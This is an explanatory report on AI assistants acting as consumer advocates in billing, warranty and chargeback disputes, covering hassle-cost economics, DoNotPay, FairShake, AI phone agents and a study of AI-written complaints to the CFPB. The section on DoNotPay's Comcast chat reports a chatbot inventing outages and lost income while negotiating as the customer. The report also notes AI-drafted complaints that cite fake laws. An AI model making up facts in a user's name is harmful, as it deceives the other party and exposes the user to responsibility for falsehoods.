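# AI Assistants as Consumer Advocates in Billing, Warranty and Chargeback Disputes

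## How a consumer dispute runs and where an assistant can act

A consumer dispute begins when a buyer asks a company to fix a problem, such as a wrong bill or a broken product, and the company refuses, offers less or does not answer. Many people now turn for help to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or to services that specialise in complaints. Here, an assistant is an AI system that helps or acts for the consumer. Companies also have their own AI systems, called company agents, which answer customers, decide refunds and contest claims.

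Gartner (2026), a business research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. For a service problem, they were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed since 2022. The sample includes both business buyers and households, and many service problems are much milder than a dispute, so the figures give only a rough idea of how many people use outside AI tools in disputes with companies.

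In a billing dispute, the consumer thinks a charge is wrong because it is too high, was made twice, or is for something they never ordered or had already cancelled. The company that sent the bill can usually correct it, so the dispute is mostly about records and contract terms.

A warranty dispute concerns a promise to repair, replace or refund a product that fails. The two sides typically disagree about whether the promise covers the fault, or about who caused it.

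In a chargeback dispute, the consumer asks the issuer, the bank that issued the card, to reverse a card payment. The issuer judges the request first.

One purchase can lead to a warranty dispute, a billing dispute and a chargeback. For example, a phone fails and the maker blames water damage, the repair shop bills the owner for an inspection nobody ordered, and the owner asks the bank for the money back.

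### The usual steps

Most disputes start with customer service, by phone, by chat or at the shop counter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, advises buyers to bring the receipt, check the return deadline and name the result they want. If the first person they deal with cannot provide it, the FTC advises buyers to ask for a manager, who will probably have more authority. The agency adds that sellers are more willing to give store credit than a refund, because credit costs them less and keeps the customer.

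A written complaint comes next. The FTC advises the buyer to include account and order numbers, what happened, what the buyer wants, copies of the documents, a deadline for the answer, and the authority to which the buyer will otherwise report the matter. Language models are well suited to drafting a letter with such a fixed form.

After that, an outside party can step in. For a card payment, this is the card issuer. In the United States, a state attorney general or consumer office may mediate, but the FTC only collects reports to detect patterns and does not resolve individual complaints. Some countries have an ombudsman, an independent body that decides complaints against companies outside court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service takes complaints about banks and insurers from people unhappy with the firm's response. The consumer organisation Which? describes the service as free and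 independent.

Arbitration and small claims court come last. An arbitrator hears both sides less formally than a judge would, and the ruling may be binding. Some companies' contracts require arbitration, so their customers give up the right to go to court. Small claims courts have simple procedures, low costs and usually no lawyers, and some US states let them hear claims of up to $25,000.

Few consumers take a dispute to court. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the UK's competition authority, asked UK consumers about a year of problems with purchases. They took some action on 78% of the problems. In those cases, they contacted the seller directly 75% of the time, used a dispute resolution service or ombudsman 5% of the time, and took legal action 1% of the time. An assistant's help in the first two steps therefore matters to far more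 people than its ability to argue in court.

### When a claim is worth the trouble

At every step the consumer can stop. Hassle cost is the time, money and effort that a consumer must spend to pursue a claim, and it explains a good deal of the stopping. Let p be the chance of winning, V the amount at stake and c the hassle cost. A claim is worth pursuing when

p × V > c

The consumer pays c whether the claim succeeds or not, whereas V arrives only with probability p.

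A consumer with an even chance of reversing a $60 charge (p = 0.5) has an expected gain of $30. If the claim takes three hours and the consumer values each hour at $15, c is $45. This is more than the expected gain, so the consumer gives up even if the company was in the wrong.

If an assistant cuts the cost to $5, the claim becomes worthwhile and leaves the consumer $25 ahead on average. If the assistant only raises p to 0.57, perhaps by writing a better letter, the expected gain is 0.57 × $60 = $34.20. That is still less than the $45 cost, so the consumer still gives up. At that cost, p would have to exceed 0.75 for the claim to be worthwhile.

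For large claims, better arguments are worth more than saved time. Someone with $1,000 at stake will pursue the claim with or without help. Raising the chance of winning by seven percentage points is worth $70 to that person, while the time saved is worth only $40. The two kinds of help are worth the same at about $571, and for smaller claims an assistant does more by saving time.

Small claims are the most common. Addario and colleagues put the median loss per problem at £32, including the value of the consumer's time. Three hours is also a reasonable guess for the effort involved. AZ Big Media's *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows* reports that in a 2025 US survey, 59% of customers with a problem said it had wasted their time, on average a full day. Groundwork Collaborative's *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), an advocacy report by Chad Maisel and the economist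 Neale Mahoney, describes how one of the two sought an airline refund that an airport agent had said was automatic. The phone line gave a wait time of more than two hours. The next day, the airline's AI phone agent failed to understand the request and hung up. The refund came after two long chats, and the whole process took about an hour.

British consumers' explanations for not acting fit the rule fairly well. They took no action on 22% of problems. In 27% of those cases they thought the problem was not serious enough (V), in 21% they expected to fail (p), and in about 17% they found the process too long, too complicated or too unclear (c). The median price of the product was £60 where they did nothing and £100 where they acted, but Addario and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a product's value and the likelihood of action.

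So more people stayed silent because they expected to fail than because of the effort involved. Some of them may have been too pessimistic. When UK consumers asked for a full or partial refund, sellers gave one in 83% of cases. The people who asked presumably had stronger cases, so this figure doesn't show how often the others would have succeeded. But it suggests that an assistant could help some people just by correcting a wrong guess about p.

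Success also depends on the kind of claim. Problems with products worth up to £100 ended well for the consumer 58% of the time, but those with products worth more than £5,000 did so only 23% of the time. When consumers reported that a company had not honoured a warranty, 39% of cases ended well, compared with 53% of other cases. Part of this gap arises because the warranty group includes only cases in which the company had at some point refused the consumer.

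### Why a company may gain from hassle

Some hassle is accidental, because calls arrive at random and no company can staff for every peak. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) argues that hassle can also be profitable, so a company may keep it even where removing it would cost nothing.

In a mathematical model of tiered customer service, first-level staff take every complaint but have little authority to pay. A customer who wants more must escalate to a manager, which takes more time and patience. Each customer weighs the extra money against the extra trouble, and those with less severe complaints stop at the first level.

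As a hypothetical example, suppose that first-level staff may give at most $20, that a manager pays valid claims in full, and that reaching the manager takes time the customer values at $45. A customer with a valid $60 complaint would gain only $40 more by escalating, so they settle for $20. A customer with a valid $200 complaint would gain $180 more, so they escalate. The company pays the large claim in full but keeps $40 of the small one.

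The same design also screens out unfounded claims, which is the legitimate reason for friction. Suppose someone invents a $200 complaint and has a one-in-five chance of deceiving the manager. Escalating is worth 0.2 × $180 = $36 to that person, so they also stop at $20. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), Dukes and Zhu's account for general readers, gives the example of a retailer that makes customers bring in a laptop to prove that it is defective. The trip inconveniences honest customers, but it makes a false claim very unlikely to succeed.

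Requiring customers to bring a laptop to the counter is easier to defend than making them wait on hold, because the laptop is evidence. An hour on hold takes as much time from honest callers as from dishonest ones, so it doesn't help the company tell them apart. The company learns only that the callers who stay on the line have more to gain.

If an assistant lowers the cost of reaching the manager to $5, the customer with the $60 complaint escalates, but so does the liar, whose $36 is now well above the cost. An assistant that reduces hassle for everyone removes both screens.

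How far companies would tolerate this is hard to say. Dukes (2016), in *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, an early version of the model, concluded that tiers pay only if consumers' hassle costs are high enough. It would follow that widespread use of assistants could make tiers pointless, though a company might then look for some other obstacle. The effect on prices is unclear. In the early version, larger hassle costs go with higher prices. Yet Zhu, in a summary by the University of Minnesota, expected companies that depend on long-standing customers to use fewer tiers, pay more relief and charge more to cover it. (Relief is anything a company gives in answer to a complaint, whether money or another remedy.)

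Some customers also face more hassle than others. Dukes and Zhu cite studies suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may be among them, and in their model a company pays out less when its customers find complaining harder. The *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (2025), by the US customer-service consultancy CCMC, found that complainants who called themselves upper class were nearly twice as satisfied with the outcome as everyone else. They might be more persistent, or companies might be more eager to please customers they value. If persistence explains the gap, an assistant could narrow it.

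The evidence that companies behave as the model predicts is limited. Dukes and Zhu examined customer service at more than a dozen companies and interviewed call-centre managers. At one Indian call centre, which served a seller of language courses, first-level staff could not offer refunds and told anyone who insisted to ring the US headquarters in business hours. But the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020) reported that Dukes and Zhu relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries. The model shows that deliberate hassle can be profitable, but how much of the hassle customers face is deliberate remains an open question.

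Groundwork Collaborative cites two cases from regulators. In a lawsuit, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that Comerica Bank intentionally dropped calls before customers reached a representative. The group also describes a Toyota lending company whose staff had to keep promoting products until a customer had asked three times to cancel, and then required the request in writing. These are extreme cases chosen by an advocacy group.

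CCMC found that a record 40% of complainants were delighted or completely satisfied in 2025, though 68% called complaining an effort. Some lawmakers have begun to limit that effort. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that from January 2027, businesses in the state must try to transfer a customer from a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call the customer back.

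### Drafting, advising and acting

Assistants differ in how much of the work they take over. At a minimum, the assistant drafts a letter, form or chat message from the consumer's account of the dispute, and the consumer checks and sends it. Digital Transactions' *Consumers Are Tasking AI To Help With Returns* (2026) reported a survey in which half of consumers used AI tools to help draft return or refund claims. The survey came from Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to retailers and has an interest in a high figure.

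An assistant that drafts the letter saves the consumer writing time but not waiting time. If writing takes one of the three hours in the $60 example, the cost falls to $30, which only equals the expected gain, so the claim is still not worth making. If the better letter also raises p to 0.57, the expected gain rises to $34.20 and slightly exceeds the cost.

A draft can also do harm. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Using AI to write complaints to travel companies won't work*, argues that travellers' complaints to airlines, hotels and cruise lines go wrong when they use AI to write them. She is an ombudsman columnist, a journalist who takes up readers' unresolved complaints, so she would seldom see letters that worked. Her experience is therefore better evidence of how drafts fail than of how often they do.

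An assistant advises by explaining which rule or contract term applies, what evidence would prove the point, when the deadline falls, how much to ask for and where to go next. Good advice can raise p, and it can raise V if the consumer was about to ask for too little. It can also show that the claim is hopeless, which saves the consumer all of c.

Consumers ask for advice because they don't know the rules, so bad advice is harder for them to spot than a bad letter. Which? reports a warning from the Financial Ombudsman Service that AI-generated complaints often contain fake laws and rulings, or misquote real ones, and that such complaints increasingly cause delays.

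When an assistant acts for the consumer, it sends the messages or makes the call itself. Gartner found that generative AI had already completed a task for 58% of the customers who use it, though booking an appointment would count. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes a service that phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls. Acting is the form of help that can cut c from $45 to something like $5, because the assistant does the waiting. The assistant also makes statements in the consumer's name that the consumer may never have heard.

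In one design, described in Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Identify a New Customer Service Paradigm*, the assistant makes the call while the consumer listens, adds information when necessary and can take over at any point. The students identified billing problems and warranty claims as among the main customer service problems, and both require the assistant to handle personal data. Listening helps the consumer catch a false statement or refuse a bad deal, but it takes up much of the time the assistant could have saved.

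## DoNotPay, FairShake and AI phone agents

Businesses began selling help with disputes several years before ChatGPT. DoNotPay fills in forms and writes letters, FairShake prepares arbitration claims, and newer services, such as Pine, call companies on their customers' behalf. DoNotPay and Pine mainly reduce the hassle for consumers, while FairShake makes it expensive for the company to refuse.

### Parking tickets

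Joshua Browder founded DoNotPay in 2015, when he was 18 and had collected at least 30 parking tickets in London. According to the ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*, a driver typed in the details of a ticket and the chatbot wrote a notice of appeal. The Register's *Chatbot lawyer shreds $2.5m in parking tickets* (2016) adds that the chatbot first asked a few questions to find out whether the driver had grounds for a challenge. It could also file the appeal in Britain, but drivers in New York had to file their own, as Eha reported in *You Can Now Appeal Parking Tickets Via Bot in New York City* (2016).

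A simple form works well for parking appeals because the procedure is rigid and a few facts decide many cases. A lawyer could cost more than the fine, but the tool was free, which made an appeal worth the trouble for drivers who would otherwise have paid.

Browder's success figures rose quickly. In December 2015 he reported 86,000 appeals and 30,000 cancelled fines, a success rate of about 35%. In April 2016 Eha reported 101,000 appeals and a 44% success rate, and in June The Register reported 160,000 wins out of 250,000 appeals, or 64%. The April and June figures are consistent only if about 78% of the appeals added between the two reports succeeded, or if many older appeals were still awaiting a decision in April.

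David Colarusso, a lawyer and data scientist, tried to check the numbers in 2017, and Techdirt's *Here’s The Article We Didn’t Run Back In 2017 About DoNotPay* contains his findings. The 86,000 "appeals" were documents that the chatbot had produced, and Browder estimated that drivers never submitted 10% to 20% of them. Browder calculated the 30,000 wins by applying the success rate from a poll of users to all 86,000 documents. If that rate holds only for submitted documents, the number of wins falls to between 24,000 and 27,000. Drivers who won may also have been more likely to answer the poll, which would inflate the rate.

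Browder told Colarusso that he had a ticket number for every document. The numbers would have allowed a check against council records, but he declined to share them, saying that this would betray his users' trust. Colarusso did not think Browder had set out to deceive anyone.

Even an accurate success rate wouldn't show how much the chatbot helped. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) compared Browder's figure of 60% with the roughly 40% of challenged tickets that are dismissed in Los Angeles. But DoNotPay had not yet launched there, and its questions screened out drivers with no grounds for appeal. Many users might also have appealed without the chatbot. In the five London boroughs for which Colarusso found data, challenges rose by less than 3% over the year, though he considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

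### The Comcast chat

DoNotPay has sold subscriptions since 2019, for a time at $36 every two months. At that price, the subscription alone costs more than the $30 expected gain from disputing the $60 charge in the earlier example. It is worth buying only for people with a larger dispute or several disputes.

In December 2022 Browder demonstrated a chatbot built on OpenAI's language model. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Negotiate Comcast Bills Down For You* describes the demonstration, in which a DoNotPay engineer asked the chatbot to lower an internet bill from Comcast, a US cable company, without changing the plan. The chatbot clicked through Comcast's menu until a live agent joined the chat, then sent a long complaint. It threatened to cancel the service and perhaps take legal action. Comcast took $10 a month off the bill.

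Boing Boing's *Watch this AI negotiate a Comcast bill reduction* (2022) prints part of the exchange. Writing as the customer, the chatbot reported two outages with exact dates and times, one in Pacific time and the other in Eastern time, and said they had led to lost wages and contracts. Browder admitted to Vice that nobody had told the chatbot about any outages and that "it made it up", although on Twitter he wrote that it had "just exaggerated" them. He said that the public version would not invent facts, but would still cite laws and threaten to leave.

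The false story may not have been necessary, because a threat to cancel can be enough to win a discount. The chatbot used both, so the demonstration doesn't show how much each contributed. It was also a single success that the company chose to publicise.

The discount saved $120 a year, but a DoNotPay subscription cost $36 every two months, or $216 a year. A customer who subscribed only for this discount would have lost $96 over the year by staying subscribed, or gained $84 by cancelling after the first payment. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleged that cancelling DoNotPay was "nearly impossible".

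### Legal letters and the FTC case

DoNotPay also advertised help with contract disputes, defamation and small claims, and called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". These disputes depend on many more facts than a parking ticket does. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, when a user wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for only a short phrase about the incident. It then wrote a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court case could be costly.

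Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, tested the service with invented disputes. She asked for three documents and received one, an undated letter demanding payment for a breach of contract. The letter included an interest rate that the chatbot had not asked her about and that was lower than the maximum in her area. A real user who sent it might have asked for less than they could have claimed, so a bad draft can lower V as well as p in the earlier formula.

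The FTC charged DoNotPay with claiming, falsely or without evidence, that its service operated like a human lawyer. According to the complaint, the advertising implied that the service did the following:

- applied the relevant law to each subscriber's situation
- used legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed deadlines, limits on compensation and the wrong court
- found legal violations on subscribers' business websites and advised on how to fix them

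The agency also challenged two specific claims as false. DoNotPay had advertised that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of violations using only an email address. It had also said its general membership included documents, such as a residential lease, that were not available.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features operated like a human lawyer. According to the complaint, employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the legal documents and advice, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. The complaint doesn't compare DoNotPay's letters with ones written by lawyers or count how many users won. It is strong evidence that DoNotPay had no basis for its advertising, but weaker evidence about how its users fared.

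The final order, dated January 14, 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it may advertise that a service operates like a human lawyer, or make claims about how well the service performs, only if the claims are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. This restriction applies to any of its online products that purport to do professional work, including accounting and medical services. DoNotPay also may not misrepresent its ability to check documents for legal violations, the legal fees a customer will save or the features a subscription includes. The order lasts at least 20 years.

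DoNotPay is still allowed to write letters. Some members of the public asked the FTC to require disclaimers, independent audits and limits on data collection, but it declined, reasoning that the company would need evidence before making any claim about performance (FTC, 2025). A company that makes only modest claims can therefore avoid much of the testing.

DoNotPay responded that the complaint concerned services it had discontinued long ago and a few hundred of its millions of customers, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

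The company also faced accusations of practising law without a licence. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, sent it a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023. A customer in California sued on the same ground and said some of his documents were too badly drafted to use. DoNotPay agreed to settle that case in June 2024. In Illinois, a judge dismissed a law firm's suit because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay harmed it. Neither outcome decided whether a company practises law when its software drafts a legal letter.

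*Don't Scapegoat Robots to Protect the Lawyer Monopoly on Services* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2023) argues that the United States should reform its rules on the unlicensed practice of law so that more people can get legal help, including from AI used responsibly. The case is strongest for small disputes, where hardly anyone would hire a lawyer. False advertising would still be illegal under looser licensing rules.

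### FairShake and the cost of arbitration

FairShake, led by the lawyer Teel Lidow, helped telecom customers take disputes to arbitration, as many of their contracts require. Arbitration is much harder for a company to ignore than even an excellent letter.

To take a company to arbitration without help, a customer has to find the right forms, identify the company's official address for legal papers and send a notice by certified mail. After a waiting period, they file a second set of documents with the arbitration body. The Indiana Lawyer's *Online provider FairShake helps consumers maneuver arbitration process* describes how FairShake automated this paperwork, starting from the customer's short account of the problem. FairShake gave no legal advice and took payment only if the customer got a refund or credit.

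An arbitration claim puts pressure on a business because the business pays most of the fees. *Costs of Arbitration*, from the American Arbitration Association, one of the two main US bodies that run consumer arbitrations, lists a $225 filing fee for the consumer. The business pays a $375 filing fee and a $1,400 case management fee, plus further fees for a hearing. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, puts the total cost to the business at around $5,000 or more.

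Let F be the fees a company must pay to contest a claim. With p and V as before, contesting it costs the company, on average,

F + p × V

The company saves money by settling for anything less than the expected cost of contesting the claim. For the $60 charge, with an even chance of winning and counting only the first two fees, that cost is $1,775 in fees plus an expected loss of $30, or $1,805. Refunding the $60 at once would be cheaper.

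With a letter, F is close to zero. If the consumer is sure to pursue the claim, refusing costs the company $30 on average, or $34.20 if a better letter raises p to 0.57. If the company expects the consumer to give up, refusing costs it almost nothing. A better letter therefore has to persuade someone, whereas an arbitration claim can bring a settlement even when the company is sure it is right.

The main objection to this approach is that even weak claims are expensive for a company to contest. If the consumer has only a 5% chance of winning, contesting the $60 claim still costs the company $1,778. ACC Docket's *How to Avoid Mass Arbitration Claims*, written for companies' lawyers, warns that a customer can complete a FairShake claim in five minutes and that each claim can cost the company almost $5,000. A company that expects many weak claims may choose to fight a few at a loss to discourage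 the rest.

The consumer's own fee also limits the method, because paying $225 to recover $60 makes no sense unless the company refunds the fee. For a claim that small, the threat works best during the waiting period, before either side has paid anything.

FairShake assisted 71% of the consumer arbitrations completed without a lawyer in 2021 and 63% in 2022, according to the company's own analysis, *FairShake Analysis Highlights Challenges Facing the Consumer Arbitration System* (Kornblith, 2023). That was fewer than 2,000 cases each year. Waiting times and unsuccessful outcomes were rising.

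FairShake's *Consumer claims sent to private courts take 9 months to resolve* (2019) found that most consumer claims ended in secret settlements, which makes it harder to find out what claimants received. FairShake reported that 98% of claims against American Express ended this way in one quarter of 2019. These figures cover consumer arbitration in general, not just FairShake's customers. They are consistent with companies settling to avoid the fees, but a settlement could be a full refund or a token payment.

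The American Association for Justice's *Forced Arbitration by Corporations Surges to Unprecedented Levels* reports that fewer than 0.2% of consumers in mass claims, in which many people file at once, won a monetary award. An award is an arbitrator's decision, so the figure would leave out people who settled. The association represents trial lawyers and opposes forced arbitration.

Some companies didn't pay their arbitration fees. FairShake's *In a first, and a victory for consumers, Charter Communications booted* (2019) reported that the American Arbitration Association had excluded Charter, a cable company, for repeatedly failing to pay in a subscriber's case. The exclusion exposed Charter to class actions, which its arbitration clause was meant to prevent. Later that day, FairShake saw signs that the association had let Charter pay its debts and return.

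In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that thousands of consumers could not force Samsung to arbitrate after the company refused to pay its share of the filing fees. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *Wallrich v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, the court relied heavily on the arbitration association's rules, which allow it to end a case when a party doesn't pay. If a company can refuse to pay the fees, they no longer give it a reason to settle. Consumers may still be able to sue, but small claims are rarely worth a lawyer's time.

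Other companies rewrote their contracts. Kornblith (2022), in *Arbitration clauses of many large companies include features that restrict consumer rights*, found that at least ten of 25 companies that often faced consumer arbitration had added obstacles. Some slowed down groups of similar claims, some reserved the right to move a case to small claims court, and some required customers to take part in a conference before filing, which restores some of the hassle that FairShake had removed.

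### AI phone agents

An AI phone agent calls the company on the customer's behalf, gets through the menu, waits on hold, explains what the customer wants and responds to any offer. It needs the customer's account details and permission to speak for them.

These services can charge a subscription, as the Grok service described earlier does, or a success fee, which is a share of what they save the customer. A subscriber pays even if the bill stays the same. A success fee removes that risk, but customers who save more pay more. The service's interests can differ from the customer's under either arrangement.

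Pine sells an AI assistant that makes such calls. Its *When Companies Refuse to Talk to Your AI*, last updated in May 2026, lists "typical" savings of $10 to $60 a month from negotiating with five US telecom providers. For Xfinity, Comcast's internet brand, it gives $20 to $60, at least twice what DoNotPay's chatbot obtained. These numbers appear in a guide to negotiating in person, so they are not results of AI calls, and Pine cites no study or customer records for them. Some of the savings come from moving to a cheaper plan, which leaves the customer with less service. A fair test would compare customers who used an agent with similar customers who made their own calls, keep the plan the same and subtract the agent's fee.

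Some companies hang up on AI callers. Pine, a vendor whose calls fail when companies refuse them, says T-Mobile, AT&T and Verizon refuse them most often. It says that some representatives ask callers whether they are real people, that staff learn to listen for very regular speech without natural hesitation, and that some companies forbid negotiating with automated systems. Pine's account includes no statement from the three companies.

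A representative may be right to refuse to discuss an account with an AI caller if they can't confirm that the customer authorised the call, and Pine accepts that companies may have legitimate security concerns. But in Dukes and Zhu's model, a company that profits from hassle would also want to keep AI callers out. A company worried only about authorisation could ask the customer to join the call briefly and confirm it. Refusing every AI caller, even with the customer on the line, would be harder to justify on security grounds.

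When a company hangs up, Pine suggests that the customer go to a shop with an AI-written script that includes competitors' prices, answers to likely objections and a target discount. It also recommends complaining to the FTC or the telecoms regulator, and says this prompts a review by the company's executives. That is doubtful for the FTC, because the agency doesn't resolve individual complaints.

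The script may improve the customer's chances, but the customer still has to make the trip. With the earlier figures of $5 for an AI call and an expected gain of $30, and ignoring the service's fee, the agent is worth trying if the company accepts more than one in six such calls. If the company refuses, the $60 charge is once again not worth pursuing.

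## AI-written complaints to the US financial regulator

A financial company can hang up on an AI caller, but the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) expects it to answer complaints that the bureau forwards. For more than a decade, the CFPB also published many of these complaints with the type of response each company gave, so researchers could check whether complaints written with AI did better than others.

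### How a complaint reaches the company

The consumer describes the problem in an online form, which usually takes less than 10 minutes, according to the CFPB's *Learn how the complaint process works*. The agency checks that the complaint is complete and sends it to the company through a secure website. The company has 15 calendar days to respond, or up to 60 if its first response is not final, according to the CFPB's *Your company's role in the complaint process*. The consumer then has 60 days to comment on the response.

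The company decides what to offer in response to a CFPB complaint, knowing that the regulator can see its answer and look for patterns across complaints. The CFPB does not rule on individual complaints or verify what consumers write. Because the form is quick and the company has to reply, complaining already takes little effort. An assistant can save the consumer little time, so its main value is raising the chance of success.

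The company also labels its own response. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists three main labels:

- **Monetary relief:** the company gives the consumer a measurable, verifiable amount of money.
- **Non-monetary relief:** the company provides another verifiable remedy, such as correcting a credit report, stopping a debt collector's calls or restoring access to an account.
- **Explanation:** the company gives its reasons but no relief.

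A company can also return a complaint without addressing its substance, for example if it suspects fraud or believes an unauthorised third party sent it.

Credit reporting made up 88% of complaints in 2025. Companies gave non-monetary relief in 40% of those cases and money in 0.02%. For credit card complaints, they gave non-monetary relief in 19% of cases and money in 12%. Card companies reported paying $20.7 million, an average of more than $1,400 for each complaint that led to a payment. A few large refunds may account for much of that average.

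### How often AI-written complaints succeeded

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They could include only complaints whose writers had agreed to publication. They counted both monetary and non-monetary relief as success.

A commercial detection program estimated the probability that AI had helped write each complaint. Shin and colleagues classed a complaint as "Likely-AI" if it scored at least 99% and as "Likely-Human" if it scored 5% or less. Most scores fell near one end or the other. Lower thresholds, such as 80% or 70%, flagged more complaints from before ChatGPT's release, and those flags were almost certainly mistakes. A second detector agreed with the first on 94.1% of the texts compared.

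The share of complaints that Shin and colleagues classified as likely AI-written rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. The true share was probably higher. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method designed for whole collections rather than single documents, and estimated that 15.3% of complaint text was AI-assisted in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Shin and colleagues' human group may therefore include some AI-assisted complaints, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

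After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief for 49.3% of complaints likely written with AI and 39.9% of those likely written by humans alone, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. Part of the gap existed because the two groups complained about different things at different times. When Shin and colleagues accounted for the date and about 200 types of issue, the gap shrank to roughly 5 points, based on the coefficient they report.

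### Separating the letter from the writer

Even people who complain about the same problem in the same month may differ in ways that affect the outcome. Those who use AI might be more persistent, for example, or have weaker evidence. Shin and colleagues tried to account for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make people more likely to use AI but have no other effect on whether they get relief.

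Suppose that two towns are alike except that one has better internet access. In the better-connected town, 12% of complainants use AI, compared with 8% in the other. Companies grant relief to 40.28% of complainants in the first town and 40% in the second. If AI use is the only reason for the difference, four extra AI users per 100 complainants produced 0.28 extra successes. Each AI user's chance of relief therefore rose by

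0.28 / 4 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

The two instruments were the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home, both measured by zip code before ChatGPT's release. Internet access makes AI easier to use, and people less comfortable in English have more to gain from help with writing. Likely-AI complaints were more common where either share was higher.

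Shin and colleagues first used a regression to predict AI use from the instruments and other characteristics. They then estimated the effect of AI use on relief in a second regression, controlling for the part of AI use that the first regression did not predict. They also accounted for the month, state, financial product, issue, and local income, education and employment. To compare complaints with similar content, they included a numerical representation of each text's meaning.

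They estimated that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). This is close to the increase from 0.50 to 0.57 in the earlier examples, and is worth about $4 on a $60 claim.

The second regression also suggested that people who were less likely to get relief were more likely to use AI. Shin and colleagues therefore describe AI as an "equalizer" that helps disadvantaged consumers. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, AI use grew fastest in areas where many people spoke a language other than English at home. Liang and colleagues found that AI-assisted text was slightly more common in areas with less education (19.9%, against 17.4% elsewhere), but less common outside highly urban areas (10.9%, against 18.2% within them).

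Another explanation is that some people may turn to AI because they have little evidence for their claims, which also makes them less likely to get relief. The regression can't distinguish them from people who have a good claim but struggle to express it.

### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate is wrong if internet access or language affects relief other than through AI use. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), which used CFPB complaints as an example, raised the possibility that financial institutions treat minority complainants more adversarially. Such treatment could distort the results for areas where many people speak another language, because companies know their customers' names and addresses. Shin and colleagues reply that complaint handlers have instructions to focus on the consumer's account of the problem and are unlikely to look up statistics about a zip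 code.

They also tested the instruments on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If the instruments affected relief through something other than AI use, and it already existed in those years, the earlier complaints should show a link too. They found no statistically significant link.

This is reassuring about large distortions, but even a small one could matter. In the example of the two towns, if 0.1 of the 0.28-point difference had some other cause, the estimated effect of AI would fall from 7 points to 4.5. The pre-ChatGPT test was too imprecise to rule out such small distortions. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that it could have missed direct effects several times as large as the effect the instruments are supposed to reveal.

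The test also can't detect a confounding influence that began after 2022. The CFPB says credit repair companies and social media influencers have encouraged people to file complaints. These companies and influencers might have spread both AI-written templates and better tactics in the same areas.

The confidence interval is also surprisingly narrow. The instruments explain little of the variation in who used AI, so a conventional calculation using them would have a margin of error of tens of percentage points, not two. Most of the precision must come from comparing AI users with other people and from the statistical model's assumptions. The 6.9-point estimate is therefore closer to a careful comparison of similar complaints than to the result of a natural experiment.

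As further support, Shin and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, relief rose about 5.7 points more in regions where AI-written complaints eventually appeared than in regions where they never did. But by their measure, AI wrote no more than about a tenth of complaints. If each AI-written complaint gained 6.9 points, the regional average would rise by only about one point. Something else probably raised relief in those regions, and it may have affected the main estimate too.

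In June 2026 the CFPB reported that companies had used different definitions of non-monetary relief, which makes relief a weaker measure of a complaint's success. Shin and colleagues' main models account for the product and issue but not for the company that responded. If AI users complained more often about companies with a broad definition, their complaints would look more successful than they were.

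### Experiments with the facts unchanged

Shin and colleagues use the term "presentation effect" for a gain in relief that comes from how a complaint is written when the facts stay the same. They tested for this effect in three experiments in which participants acted as a company's complaint handler.

For the first two experiments, the researchers took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT edit each in three ways, to make it clearer, more coherent or more professional. Participants in a pilot study had most wanted to improve these three qualities. Each participant in the experiments read a handful of complaints about different problems, some edited and some not, and rated how likely they would be to offer money, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

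| Participants | Complaints | Average effect of editing on the rating (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | 20 originals and 60 edited versions | +0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 303 graduates with work experience in finance | The same 80 texts | +0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 406 people with work experience in finance | 50 originals and 50 clearer versions of similar length | +0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

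The third experiment shows that length alone doesn't explain why edited complaints do better. Its smaller effect may mean that length helped in the first two experiments. But the third also used different complaints and edited them only for clarity, so the results aren't directly comparable.

In an earlier pilot study, 216 people rated 108 complaints from before the release of language models. Complaints for which companies had paid money averaged 4.75 and the others 4.20, so the ratings had some connection with companies' real decisions. Editing raised ratings by more than half of this 0.55-point difference in the first two experiments, and by about a third of it in the third experiment.

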